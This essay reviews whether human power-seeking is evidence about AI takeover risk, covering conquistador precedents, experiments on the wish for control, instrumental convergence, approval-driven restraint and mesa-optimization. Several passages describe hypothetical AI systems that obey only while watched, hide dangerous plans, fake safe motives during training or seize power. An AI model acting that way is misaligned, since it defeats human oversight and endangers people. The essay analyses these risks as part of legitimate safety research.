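Armies and states are clearer cases of groups that set out to take power. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three such cases from the early sixteenth century.

| Leader | Aim | European force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | the Aztec empire, with several million people | about 500 men on landing in 1519, about 1,000 at the final assault | took the capital in 1521 |
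| Francisco Pizarro | the Inca empire, which was larger | 168 soldiers in 1532 | captured the emperor at once; Spanish control complete by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | the main ports around the Indian Ocean | usually about 1,000 men | carried out the plan of 1506 by 1513 |

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, with a tiny share of the world's resources and only moderately better technology and cunning. He infers that an AI takeover could begin with one human faction whose AI advisers are somewhat better than everyone else's, and end with the advisers in charge. It need not involve miraculous weapons or a war of humans against robots.

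He also stresses how divided the conquerors were. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and he had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. Pizarro fought a civil war against fellow conquistadors. Afonso fought Portuguese traitors and lost his position to rivals at home. No single utility function describes these groups, because their members agreed on little beyond what they needed to win battles.

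Historians dispute how much of the conquest of Mexico was the Spaniards' doing. Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that African and native allies vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and that native people saw the conflict as a civil war in which the Spaniards were important but secondary. The archaeologist David Carballo also says, in the Oxford University Press essay *Native conquistadors* (2021), that the invasion would have been impossible without native allies, above all the city-state of Tlaxcala, which had resisted the Aztecs for decades and supplied tens of thousands of warriors.

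Kokotajlo's own numbers support them. At the final assault Cortés had 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, so the Spaniards were between 0.5% and about 1.2% of the army. Kokotajlo acknowledges this and counts recruiting allies as part of the Spaniards' skill. But the Tlaxcaltecs had plans too. In their world a victorious city taxed its neighbours and mostly left their politics alone, and Carballo thinks they expected a similar arrangement. They misjudged Spain, although they won recognition as a partly self-governing "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century.

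The claim that the Spanish conquered Mexico and Peru quickly is also doubtful. ICT, a Native American news outlet, notes in its account of Restall's work that they took decades to control even the core areas. In Kokotajlo's own summary, Peru took forty years.

The other objection is that disease helped the conquistadors. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. After readers pressed him on this, Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests may need chaos. He withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories, and in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed. His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without plague or civil war, though Afonso wanted ports rather than an empire and had more support from home.

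Kokotajlo denies that he picked convenient cases, since three such conquerors came from one small region within a few decades. This answers the objection that each was a fluke, but it doesn't show how often groups try to conquer their neighbours. Corporations are a useful contrast. Grace replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the standard argument for AI catastrophe and finds that most of it still holds. Corporations pursue goals, do things no individual could, and seek power. They cause real problems, but other organized groups have limited those problems.

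A conquering group also doesn't need members who want to conquer. Restall describes many of Cortés's men as freebooting tradesmen who could barely read. Such a man might join for a share of the gold and have no opinion about who should govern Mexico. A ruler needs followers who will go along with the plan in return for something they want, such as pay, land or revenge on an old enemy.

### What individuals want

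Experiments on individuals can separate wanting control from wanting what control brings. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used a game between a principal and an agent. The principal can choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it, or leave both choices to the agent, who prefers a different project. She can also set a minimum effort for the agent and delegate only if the agent meets it.

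At her minimum, keeping control and giving it up are equally attractive to her. Each option is a gamble, with some chance of a good payoff and some chance of a bad one. In a separate stage, the experimenters asked the same people what sure sum each gamble was worth to them, with no project or agent involved. Suppose a principal values the gamble from keeping control at 20 dollars and the gamble from delegating at 23. She found the two equally attractive when the first came with the right to decide, so that right must have been worth 3 dollars to her. Her attitude to risk can't explain the gap, because it affects both valuations.

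Bartling and colleagues found, across different versions of the game, that the large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them. They suggest that this preference may explain why managers value power and why some people choose to work for themselves. In a review of related experiments, Dessein and Holden (2021) describe people who delegate too rarely and give up expected earnings to stay in control.

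David Owens and his colleagues measured a similar preference in 2014 with a simpler choice. Participants could bet that they would answer a quiz question correctly, or bet that a partner would. Based on their own estimates of who was more likely to be right, participants would have bet on themselves 56% of the time if they had cared only about money. They actually did so 65% of the time.

Betting on a quiz gives nobody power over anyone else. *Allure of Power* (2025), an economics paper, argues that economists have studied people's wish to control their own payoffs but largely ignored their wish to control other people's, although politicians, managers, parents and online moderators all have such power. It suggests that some people want power because they care how much others get. They might, for example, seek high office to make incomes more equal or less equal.

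In nine studies across Europe, the United States and India, psychologists distinguished power as influence over others from power as freedom from others' influence. Experiencing power as autonomy predicted wanting more of it, but experiencing it as influence did not. Giving people autonomy also satisfied their desire for power, but giving them influence did not.

A desire for autonomy rather than influence is reassuring only up to a point, because the two usually come together. Senior jobs tend to offer both, so a clerk who only wants people to stop telling her what to do may still compete to become the manager. If she wins, her rivals lose the post whether or not she enjoys giving orders. But unlike someone who wants influence for its own sake, she has a reason to stop once she has her freedom.

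The experiments also make it harder to use people as evidence for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with widely different goals will seek power as a means to achieve them. People in the delegation game accepted lower earnings in exchange for control. Their taste for control did not come from a calculation that it would help with their other goals, and an AI system without that taste might seek less power than a person would.

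Whether people want unlimited resources is easier to test, since money can be counted. In 2022 the psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno published a survey of nearly 8,000 people in 33 countries. They asked people to imagine their ideal life and choose one of several lotteries, with prizes from $10,000 to $100 billion. The odds were the same for every prize, so anyone whose wants had no limit should have chosen the largest. In every country, only a minority did. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less.

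The answers were hypothetical, and some people may have avoided the biggest prizes because they expected great wealth to bring trouble. Ten million dollars is also a large sum. Giving that much to each of the world's eight billion people would take 80,000 trillion dollars, more than a hundred times the world's total household wealth. People with limited wants can still compete fiercely, because those limits are far above what they have.

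### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses people to argue against the usual case for AI catastrophe. He separates three claims that writers on the subject often run together:

- Goal Realization. Some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
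- Goal Pursuit. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Each claim is stronger than the one before. Thorstad has no doubt that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So Goal Realization can be true of someone who rejects the most effective means. Goal Pursuit holds for most people in a mild form, since they work for pay. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit does not hold for most people. Thorstad writes that "precious few pursue global power", and not only because they expect to fail. He thinks most normal people find the prospect of ruling the world rather unappealing.

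In his view, formal results do not close the gap between these claims. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about agents that choose between states of a simple world. Very roughly, an agent has more power in a state if it could do well from there under many different goals. Suppose one door leads to a state in which the agent is switched off, and another leads to a room where it can choose between two other states. If each of the three states is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the favourite is in the room two times in three. So under most goals, the agent does better by staying switched on.

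Thorstad replies that counting goals in this way does not show which goals an agent is likely to have. He prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. Most ways of shuffling his values among these four outcomes would make him prefer one of the crimes, but it doesn't follow that he was likely to become a criminal. How far this example applies to AI systems depends on whether training gives them decent values as reliably as upbringing gives them to people. Still, the example shows that a large number of possible bad goals is not, by itself, a reason to expect an agent to have one.

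The evidence on individuals mostly supports his remark about world domination. The lottery survey is especially relevant because respondents could choose 100 billion dollars without giving anything up or harming anyone, and most still chose far less. That fits Thorstad's view that people hold back partly because they do not want more. The studies of autonomy also fit this view.

These studies do not settle how strongly people seek power and resources. The lottery offered money for a pleasant life, not power over others, and people may give modest answers about themselves while wanting a great deal for their religion or country. None of the studies observed what people do when they have a real chance at power. Cortés had no chance to rule an empire until he reached one. If he had answered a questionnaire in Spain, it might have shown only ordinary ambitions for land and rank.

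### A few can be enough

If only one person in a million would seize absolute power given a fair chance, that would still be 8,000 of the world's eight billion people, and one of them in the right position could start a war. A commenter on Grace's essay pointed out that some world leaders already have nuclear arsenals that could destroy almost everyone. People who most want to be in charge are also more likely to run for office or plot a coup, so rulers are probably more ambitious than the public that answers surveys.

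Thorstad quotes a well-known version of his opponents' argument by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, which assumes only that *some* misaligned AI systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. Thorstad holds that the argument requires a wide range of agents to do so, but it requires fewer if a handful can cause a disaster. Showing that most people, or most AI systems, would be content with a comfortable share does not show that the exceptions are harmless.

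The exceptions may not even need unlimited ambition to take control of others' futures. Cortés wanted only Mexico, and Afonso wanted some harbours. Their aims would count as moderate on Thorstad's scale, yet the people they defeated lost control of their future. The mammals that people displaced lost theirs to even more moderate aims, such as a larger field. A stronger party that wants only a little more than it has can ruin a weaker one if what it wants belongs to the weaker party.

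But those cases also depended on large differences in power, and Thorstad could fairly ask where an AI system's advantage would come from. Ambitious people live among others who are about as capable and can combine against them. Cortés needed something like a hundred allied warriors for every Spaniard, and most people who want to rule a country never find that many followers. Even if 8,000 people might try to become tyrants, history suggests that nearly all would fail. An AI system could be more dangerous than a person with the same ambitions if it needed fewer willing helpers.

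## Why do most people not seek power without limit?

Most people never try to rule anyone else. Their values may hold them back, if they don't want to rule or would be ashamed of what they'd have to do to get there. They may also hold back because other people are about as strong as they are and would probably stop them. Restraint that comes from values could last in an AI system much stronger than its makers, if they managed to give it those values. But restraint that depends on others being strong enough to intervene would disappear in such a system, even if it had exactly the motives of an ordinary person.

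### Weighing up a coup

It is hard to tell from watching ordinary people whether they don't seize power because they would probably fail or because they dislike harming others. Suppose a woman values an ordinary life at 1, ruling her country at R, and a failed coup, which ends in prison or death, at 0. If a coup would succeed with probability p, attempting it is worth p × R to her, so she tries only if p × R is more than 1. If she also hates harming the people in her way, the attempt is worth 0.3 less whether or not it succeeds, so she tries only if p × R is more than 1.3. When p × R is below 1, she doesn't try in either case.

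| Chance of success | Ambitious, no scruples (R = 10) | Modest wants, no scruples (R = 1.2) | Modest wants, with scruples (R = 1.2, less 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.29 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 9.90 | 1.19 | 0.89 |

If a coup has a 1% chance of success, all three women stay at home, so nobody could tell them apart by what they do. The ambitious woman attempts a coup once the chance passes 10%, and the woman with modest wants and no scruples does so once it passes 83%. The woman with scruples never tries, even if she is certain to win. So modest wants, which the lottery survey found in most people, protect others only while a coup has a large enough chance of failing. Scruples can stop someone at any odds, but a big enough prize outweighs them. If the scrupulous woman valued ruling at 10, a coup with a 99% chance of success would be worth 9.6 to her.

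Human circumstances keep both p and R low. The strongest person has to sleep, and a few weaker people together can overpower him. A ruler has to share the proceeds with his followers, and he will die within a few decades. Strong people also have a reason to support rules that protect the weak, because age or illness will probably make them weak one day. These considerations would matter much less to an AI system that did not age and could copy itself.

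### The wish for approval

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has the most detailed account of restraint as a matter of values. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he says that he expects powerful AI systems to be ruthless, so he needs to explain why people mostly aren't. He does not think the reason is that people are too dim to be ruthless. His explanation is an innate drive that he calls Approval Reward, and it works roughly like this:

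1. The brain rewards some things from birth, such as eating when hungry, and penalizes others, such as pain. People learn to want whatever leads to the rewards.
2. One of the innate rewards depends on other people. When a woman is paying attention to her friend Zoe, and Zoe is paying attention to her, Zoe's pleasure feels good to her and Zoe's displeasure feels bad.
3. The feeling spreads to similar situations, including ones where Zoe is absent and the woman only imagines what Zoe would think.
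4. The reward therefore responds to her thoughts as well as her actions. If she considers stealing from her employer, she pictures how people she admires would see her, and feels ashamed before she has done anything.
5. She comes to want the kinds of desires that those people would admire. She takes pride in following their rules when nobody is watching, and she shuns or punishes people who break them.

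The fourth step separates this drive from the usual ways of training a machine. Suppose a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices his robot following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be seen following rules, and to cheat when the programmer isn't looking. The woman can't cheat this way because she can't hide her thoughts from her own brain.

The drive also affects whether people hold on to their goals. An agent that wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep that goal, because keeping it makes a cure more likely. Preserving one's goals is part of instrumental convergence. Byrnes argues that people's wishes about their own desires come mostly from what their friends and idols would think of them, which gives people little reason to keep those desires fixed. So people change their ambitions over the years and usually think this is healthy.

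Byrnes thinks people almost never do something unpleasant now purely for a distant reward. Someone saving for a car, for example, is proud of saving and tells her friends about it, so part of the reward is immediate. This fits the earlier point that subgoals help a present-biased person only if reaching them feels good right away. Byrnes's view also suggests why few people scheme for power. Someone who plans to betray her colleagues has to imagine their disgust at every step, long before she gains anything.

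But a person can also seek power to win approval. Byrnes lists status-seeking among the drive's effects, and a politician may want high office largely because crowds will cheer. The drive limits a person's methods more than her ambition, and it limits them only where people she admires would object. Cortés's men presumably cared much more about what their comrades and their king thought of them than about what the Aztecs thought.

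Psychologists have some independent evidence that pride works as an inner reward. In a University of California news article by Estrada, the psychologist Daniel Sznycer says that people evolved a selfish streak but, in a world without police or hospitals, also needed a pull toward acts that made others value them. He calls pride the internal reward for such acts. This supports Byrnes's general idea but not his particular mechanism. Byrnes traces the drive to small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. In the comments under *Social drives 2* (2025), his longer account of the drive, he calls the details speculative because nobody has yet found those cells. Sznycer's explanation also suggests that the drive exists because of human circumstances, since people who needed their neighbours did better if they cared what the neighbours thought.

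People who seem to lack the drive are an obvious test of whether circumstances alone keep most people from seeking power without limit. Byrnes thinks the drive is very weak in one kind of sociopath, and that such people often still seek dominance, which he attributes to a separate drive. If circumstances alone were enough, sociopaths would behave much like everyone else, because they face the same police and rivals. They seem not to, but psychiatrists identify them partly by their harmful behaviour, so the comparison is somewhat circular. Byrnes also describes a former boss, whom he considers a sociopath and who now directs research at a major American university. The anecdote shows that such a person can rise a long way through ordinary institutions, but not that he would seize power if he could.

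### Who guards the guards?

The explanation from circumstances relies heavily on institutions. A clerk who is tempted to steal knows that an auditor might find out and a judge might jail her. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that social norms and institutions make it tolerably safe to delegate work to people, and that they don't yet constrain AI agents in the same way.

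Byrnes objects that institutions consist of people, such as those who count votes and guard weapons, so institutions can't explain why people behave well unless most of them already want to. He guesses that about 99% of people are motivated to follow and enforce norms as an end in itself, which gives the majority a realistic chance of catching the rest.

The arithmetic supports Byrnes. Suppose a thief escapes only if the auditor, the prosecutor and the judge are all corrupt. If 1% of officials are corrupt, independently of one another, the thief's chance of escape is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If half are corrupt, it is one in eight, and if all are, he always escapes. Corrupt officials tend to find one another, so the thief's real chance is higher. The 99% is only Byrnes's guess, but he points out that when outsiders give a good constitution to a country where corruption is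 normal, the result is not a well-run state.

An explanation based on approval must also account for why people punish rule-breakers. A reader of *Social drives 2* objected that approval might keep punishment going but couldn't start it, because nobody would expect to win approval by punishing a liar until people already understood punishment as a sign of valuing honesty. Byrnes replied with an example of two sisters. Alice wants pizza, and Beth keeps arguing for sushi. Alice gets angry because Beth is making her evening worse, not because she wants approval. People learn from scenes like this that anger at a person shows dislike of what she is doing. Someone who wants to impress an honest friend can then do it by getting angry at liars. Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out every part of the mechanism.

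So institutions seem to need people with consciences. It is less clear whether people would keep their consciences without institutions, or at least without others who might catch them. Byrnes considers both sides in his sequel, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). When he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed, which suggests that he is honest because discovery is always possible. A much cleverer agent could find lies that nobody would ever detect. But he also notices that he dreads discovery even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, and that he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public. He concludes that he mostly cares about being honest. He thinks motives like this can survive an extreme imbalance of power but don't arise automatically.

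### When the circumstances change

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) tested what happens when people are given more power. In games with real rewards, leaders decided how much they and their followers earned. They could choose options that benefited the group, or ones that increased their own earnings but reduced the group's total. In a study with 478 participants, leaders with more followers were more corrupt, and so were leaders with more discretion over the payouts.

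Another study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. Bendahan and colleagues found that more honest people made fewer selfish decisions at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone. The testosterone result is weaker evidence than the effect of power itself, because combined effects of two factors are often hard to replicate in samples of this size. John Antonakis, one of the experimenters, told Management Issues in *Power, corruption and testosterone* that corruption depends on power and "on the person too".

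These results count against the view that people carry fixed scruples into every situation. They also don't fit the simplest version of the approval account, since a leader with more followers has more people to disappoint. Byrnes could reply that the followers were strangers, not the friends or idols whose opinions matter most. The stakes were also small, and overpaying oneself in a game is very different from seizing a country. Leaders with more followers to take from may also have faced a bigger temptation, in which case the experiment changed the size of the prize as well as their freedom to take it.

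Power may also change what people value. Mead et al. (2018) hypothesized that power makes people more narcissistic, especially those with high testosterone, and that this leads to corruption. They told 206 people that they had achieved the best score on a leadership test. They told half of them that they would be the boss in a group task and control their subordinates' rewards, and the other half that they would have equal control. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* reports that the researchers concluded their hypothesis was right. If so, the woman in the coup example might develop a larger R and lose some of her scruples after taking office.

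Rulers who face few checks have often behaved terribly. Stalin and Mao each caused millions of deaths. This does not show that an average person would do the same with such power, since people who get that far have usually beaten ruthless rivals. Hereditary monarchs would be a fairer sample because they didn't have to compete for power, although they grew up expecting others to obey them. Byrnes offers Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for about thirty years, as a ruler who stayed "pretty sane and humble", but concedes that his power was not absolute. Lee is also not a particularly reassuring example because his government held political opponents without trial.

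The drive for approval could also help explain why rulers go bad. A king can choose courtiers who will approve of anything he does. One reader of Byrnes's 2025 post described deliberately replacing the person whose approval he imagined with a fictional character he chose. He said he then began to feel proud of selfish acts and stopped reacting to the deaths of people he loved. This is a single self-report, but it shows how the drive might stop restraining someone without getting weaker. Even the worst dictators needed guards and ministers, though, so history has no example of a person whom nobody could remove.

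People have much more power over animals than any dictator has over his subjects. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures too weak to resist people or retaliate against them. He thought people ought to treat such creatures gently out of humanity but would not owe them justice, and that people have the same relationship with animals. People raise livestock in enormous numbers for meat and milk, and many of these animals live badly.

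Most people still care about animals. They love their pets and would be ashamed to kick a dog. Byrnes says that people generally want others to treat animals well when it requires no sacrifice, which resembles a scruple worth 0.3 that a larger prize can outweigh. He suspects that concern for others starts from innate reactions to things like faces, voices and ways of walking, which would explain why hardly anyone pities bacteria and people disagree about flies. Culture also affects which animals people care about, and some people start to care about bees because their friends do. People can also avoid feeling concern. Byrnes compares a distressed person to litter in a park. A visitor might pick up one piece, but if litter covers the ground, she will go to another part of the park. Similar avoidance may explain why people who are kind to their dogs prefer not to think about where their meat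 comes from.

Parents show that restraint doesn't require equal strength, and that great power over someone weaker doesn't always lead to neglect. A baby can't punish anyone, yet most parents get up at night to feed it when nobody is watching. But parental love goes mainly to a person's own children, and even loving parents decide where their children live and what they eat. Parents expect to give up this control as the child grows, while an AI system that cared for people in the same way might never do so. Byrnes worries that an AI system with sympathy for people but no pride in respecting their wishes might keep everyone happy by strapping them to tables on heroin drips.

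### Predictions for AI

The two explanations give different predictions for AI systems that lack different parts of the human situation.

| The AI system | If restraint comes from values | If restraint comes from circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't care about approval, but rivals and overseers can stop it | It obeys while it expects to be caught, and looks for ways not to be | It behaves about as well as an ambitious person in a well-run country |
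| It cares about approval, but nobody can stop it | It stays restrained toward those whose approval it cares about | Its restraint fades as its power grows |
| It doesn't care about approval and nobody can stop it | It takes power if that helps with its goals | It takes power if that helps with its goals |

The explanations agree only about the last row, and even there the system has to have goals that power would serve.

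AI systems in the first row would be safest as a small minority. If AI systems also did the auditing and judging, the thief would be nearly as likely to escape as in a country where every official is corrupt. Byrnes thinks it would then be misleading to speak of norms at all, and that the only rules that would hold are ones nobody could profit from breaking, which no society has ever had. He also warns that fear of capture is different from niceness, because a ruthless system that disliked the risk of being caught would wait until it had a really good plan.

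The human evidence suggests that a system in the second row would behave worse than the values explanation predicts but better than the circumstances explanation predicts. Honest leaders behaved worse when they got more power, but most parents don't abuse theirs. Copying the human drive for admiration would also bring a new danger. People have to earn admiration because they can't directly make others feel it, but Byrnes points out that a far more powerful system could brainwash people into admiring it. Teaching it to value honesty instead might be difficult, because he expects a system to learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest.

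Which row future systems belong in depends on how developers build them. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and they already behave in ways typical of people who want approval. Byrnes takes no side on whether this would last in much more powerful models, since he doubts that language models can lead to such AI. Others dispute this, and today's leading systems are still built on language models. Systems that learn mainly from rewards would have the drive for approval only if programmers wrote it in, and nobody knows how to do that. Byrnes doesn't think the drive can fit at all into an agent that maximizes a utility function, at least on the usual assumptions.

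One commenter expects companies to avoid building frightening systems because customers want products they can understand and steer. Byrnes replies that a dangerous system would be clever enough to seem harmless, that a company could make money from it for a while even if it seemed dangerous, and that researchers build impressive things even when they don't expect a profit. The commenter is probably right that companies will pay for reliability, but ordinary use does not test what a system would do if it had a real chance to take control.

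### Safe without being human

All this assumes that an AI system must resemble a good person to be safe. Joe Carlsmith, the researcher whose argument Thorstad quotes, disputes that in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his reconstruction, they argue that current methods produce AI systems with a complicated mix of strange drives, that such a system would most like a world that is nearly worthless to people, and that a superintelligent system could take over and create that world.

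Carlsmith accepts that almost any long-term goal leads somewhere terrible if a powerful enough system pursues it without limit, unless the goal is exactly right. This is a reason not to build what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, which people would trust to shape the whole future without correction. Carlsmith wants developers to build systems that follow instructions safely and, most importantly, refuse to deceive their users, escape or seize control when they have the chance. These refusals apply to actions regardless of their outcomes. In the coup example, the system would rule out the coup before comparing any values, rather than treat its refusal as a scruple worth 0.3 that a larger prize could outweigh.

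Carlsmith thinks an AI system could have odd reasons for refusing to seize power, as long as it refuses in the situations it actually meets. Image-recognition programs similarly make mistakes on doctored pictures that no person would make, but they are reliable enough for many uses. People don't fit the usual picture of a safe AI either, since they resist anyone who tries to kill them or change their values by force, yet they aren't trying to exterminate everyone else.

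If Carlsmith is right, developers don't need to reproduce shame or pride to make an AI system safe. Reproducing these emotions wouldn't be enough either, since the leaders in the experiment presumably had both. Human restraint is therefore a poor standard for a system that nobody could remove. It is more useful as evidence that an agent can have many goals and still refuse some ways of reaching them, as when Thorstad declines to rob a bank.

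Carlsmith admits several weaknesses in his proposal. A system that rules out certain actions but still has a long-term goal may find the nearest harmful action that it hasn't ruled out. In Byrnes's example, a system that wants everyone to be blissful and also respects social norms might gradually shift the norms until they allow what it wants. Byrnes responds that a system that really cared about norms might notice the shift and object. Carlsmith also grants that strange motives make a system's behaviour harder to predict in new situations, and that a system might only pretend to have safe motives during training. He says it is extremely dangerous to rely on strange systems that are smarter than people, and hopes that weaker ones can first help researchers find something better.

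Developers also can't safely give an AI system a real chance to take over to see whether it refuses. They have to infer the answer from lower-stakes tests, just as Bendahan and colleagues could give the leaders in their study control over other people's earnings but not over a country.

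## Does evolution or individual learning correspond to training an AI?

Natural selection shaped the human genome over many thousands of generations, and each person's brain then learns from experience. In Byrnes's account of the wish for approval, genes build the reward and experience determines whose approval a person wants. Anyone who uses humans as evidence about AI has to decide which of these processes corresponds to training, and writers who choose differently reach very different conclusions.

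Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting the parameters of a neural network, which are billions or trillions of numbers. They give the network examples or tasks, score what it does, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. This procedure is called gradient descent.

### Evolution as the training process

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) compares natural selection to training and a person to the trained system. It first distinguishes what a thing is for from what it tries to do. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it doesn't look for ways to do so. The paper calls something an optimizer only if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally.

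Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches for parameters that score well. Sometimes the network that comes out of training may be an optimizer too, with an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and describe the situation as two nested searches:

θ* = the θ that maximizes E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = the π that maximizes E[O_mesa(π given θ)]

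Here θ is a complete setting of the parameters, π is a way of behaving, and E is the expected value. O_base is the score the developers use, and O_mesa is the network's own objective. Training compares only the scores of different behaviours, not O_mesa with O_base, so any internal objective that leads to the same behaviour during training scores equally well.

Suppose an agent learns to find the door in a hundred mazes, and every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would both score 100 out of 100. In a new maze with a blue door and a red object, the agent that seeks red things would go to the object instead of the door.

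Hubinger and colleagues think something similar happened to people. To a first approximation, natural selection favours organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives pass on. Most organisms, such as plants, rely on built-in responses and don't plan. People do plan, but to get food, comfort, company and sex rather than to increase their fitness. In ancestral conditions, those things usually led to surviving children. Some modern people choose to have them without having children.

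Selection would produce such substitutes for two reasons. A child who cared only about fitness would have to work out that stubbing her toe slightly lowers her chance of reproducing twenty years later. It is much easier for her to dislike pain. Early humans also couldn't have learned about DNA from anything they saw, so to want to spread it they would have needed an inborn idea of it, and a genome has little room for complicated ideas.

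Eliezer Yudkowsky used the example of contraception in an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, observing that agents who cared purely about fitness would have sex only to reproduce. He and Nate Soares made the comparison with evolution central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The obvious objection is that most people do want children. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *A lot of people want kids*, a page on the book's website, that sperm banks have to pay their donors and that most tyrants never tried to use their power to have thousands of children.

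They then imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery. It prevents every illness and lengthens her healthy life without changing her personality. They expect that most parents would eventually welcome it, because parents love their children and not their children's DNA. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* describes a harsher offer, in which a person dies now and an entity made from her atoms takes her place and spreads her genes as effectively as possible. Hardly anyone would accept that offer.

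Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same gap in AI. If developers train a system to be friendly, it may care about friendliness only the way people care about fitness. If so, as it gained more power, it would find its own equivalents of birth control and DNA-free children, which would satisfy its version of friendliness but be worthless to people.

### How badly do people miss the target?

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an evocative analogy that would not survive intense scrutiny, though they think it goes some way toward proving that such a mismatch can exist.

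Other writers doubt that people have departed from fitness as far as the argument requires. One critic, in *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, points out that "gene" can mean either a stretch of DNA or a unit of inheritance, which is whatever passes a trait from parent to child. Natural selection works on units of inheritance. If it favoured the DNA molecule, animals would carry extra copies of their DNA in every cell, which would burden them very little, but they don't. Most people want there to be future people much like themselves, so in this critic's view they at least partly want what natural selection favours.

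The distinction weakens the example of the DNA-free child. If the new machinery passed traits on to the grandchildren as faithfully as DNA does, parents who chose it would lose nothing relevant to natural selection. The example works only if the treatment also ends inheritance.

The critic adds that a stronger desire for children might have left fewer people alive today, since people's other drives led to industry and a population explosion. A commenter replies that nobody could define or measure this. The number of babies can be measured, and it is far higher than chance would produce but far lower than people could have. The commenter would probably call an AI system misaligned if it scored far above chance on its training signal but far below what it could achieve.

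*Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* argues the opposite, that the human record is weak evidence that a trained system would keep pursuing the goal its developers trained it to pursue. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much of that goal the system has to keep. People still raise and love their children, so evolution's result looks quite good if partial success is enough. Yudkowsky and Soares think it isn't, because a powerful system that cared about people only slightly might keep a few of them on a small preserve and use everything else for something pointless.

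### Childhood as the training process

In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a different comparison, in which a brain's learning from birth corresponds to training. Turner argued that people are the only known general intelligences with values that other people can live with, so anyone who wants to build such a mind should find out how human values form. Their theory rests on three assumptions about the brain:

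- Most of its circuits start out in a largely random state, and genes do not hard-wire them.
- It constantly predicts what will happen next and corrects itself when it is wrong.
- Inborn circuits reward fairly simple things, as in Byrnes's account, and each reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it.

Pope and Turner illustrate the process with a baby who happens to sip some apple juice. The sugar triggers a reward, so she becomes more likely to grab a pouch of juice when she sees one. Later she learns to keep track of things she can't see. One day she turns round, finds the juice that was behind her and drinks it. The reward strengthens turning round as well as grabbing, and it ties both to her idea of where the juice is. After many such episodes she has a cluster of habits and plans that aim at juice. Pope and Turner call such a cluster a shard.

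*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner then worked, applies the same idea to friendship. A person feels rewarded when her friend smiles, and this strengthens the thoughts that came before the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke.

According to this theory, the baby comes to want juice rather than reward. No thought about her reward circuit helped her get the juice, so the reward didn't strengthen any such thought. If someone later offers to stimulate the circuit with a wire in her brain, she turns the offer down because she can predict that she would drink less juice afterwards. Pope and Turner think this is one reason why most people do not want pure reward. The theory also explains why a person would refuse a pill that made her 10% more willing to accept murder, since her present values count against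 a future with more murder.

Addictive drugs complicate this explanation, because people who take them often come to want them badly. The theory can account for this, since taking the drug led to reward and people learned to want it. But this implies that a person refuses pure reward partly because she hasn't yet had it. Similarly, an AI system that found a way to raise its own score during training would learn to do it again.

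Shards are also stronger in situations like the ones in which they formed. Someone trying to eat less sugar may avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket because she knows that seeing the sweets will make her want them more. An expected-utility maximizer who cared about health and sweets would have no need to do this, since she could walk down the aisle and make the best choice. Pope and Turner think present bias has a similar cause, but they admit that they can't yet explain why immediate and delayed rewards should activate different shards.

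One reader objected that political attitudes are partly heritable, even though no gene can contain the idea of a political party. Turner replied that genes can affect how a brain learns without containing what it learns, which is presumably how mathematical ability runs in families. This seems reasonable, but it leaves open how much a person's values depend on her genes and how much on her experiences.

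### Pope's objections and the replies

Pope replied to Yudkowsky in 2023, objecting mainly that natural selection acts on the genome, whereas AI training changes a network's parameters. He compares the genome to the code that sets up a training run, and the connections in a person's brain to the trained parameters. Parents don't pass those connections on, so every child starts learning from the beginning.

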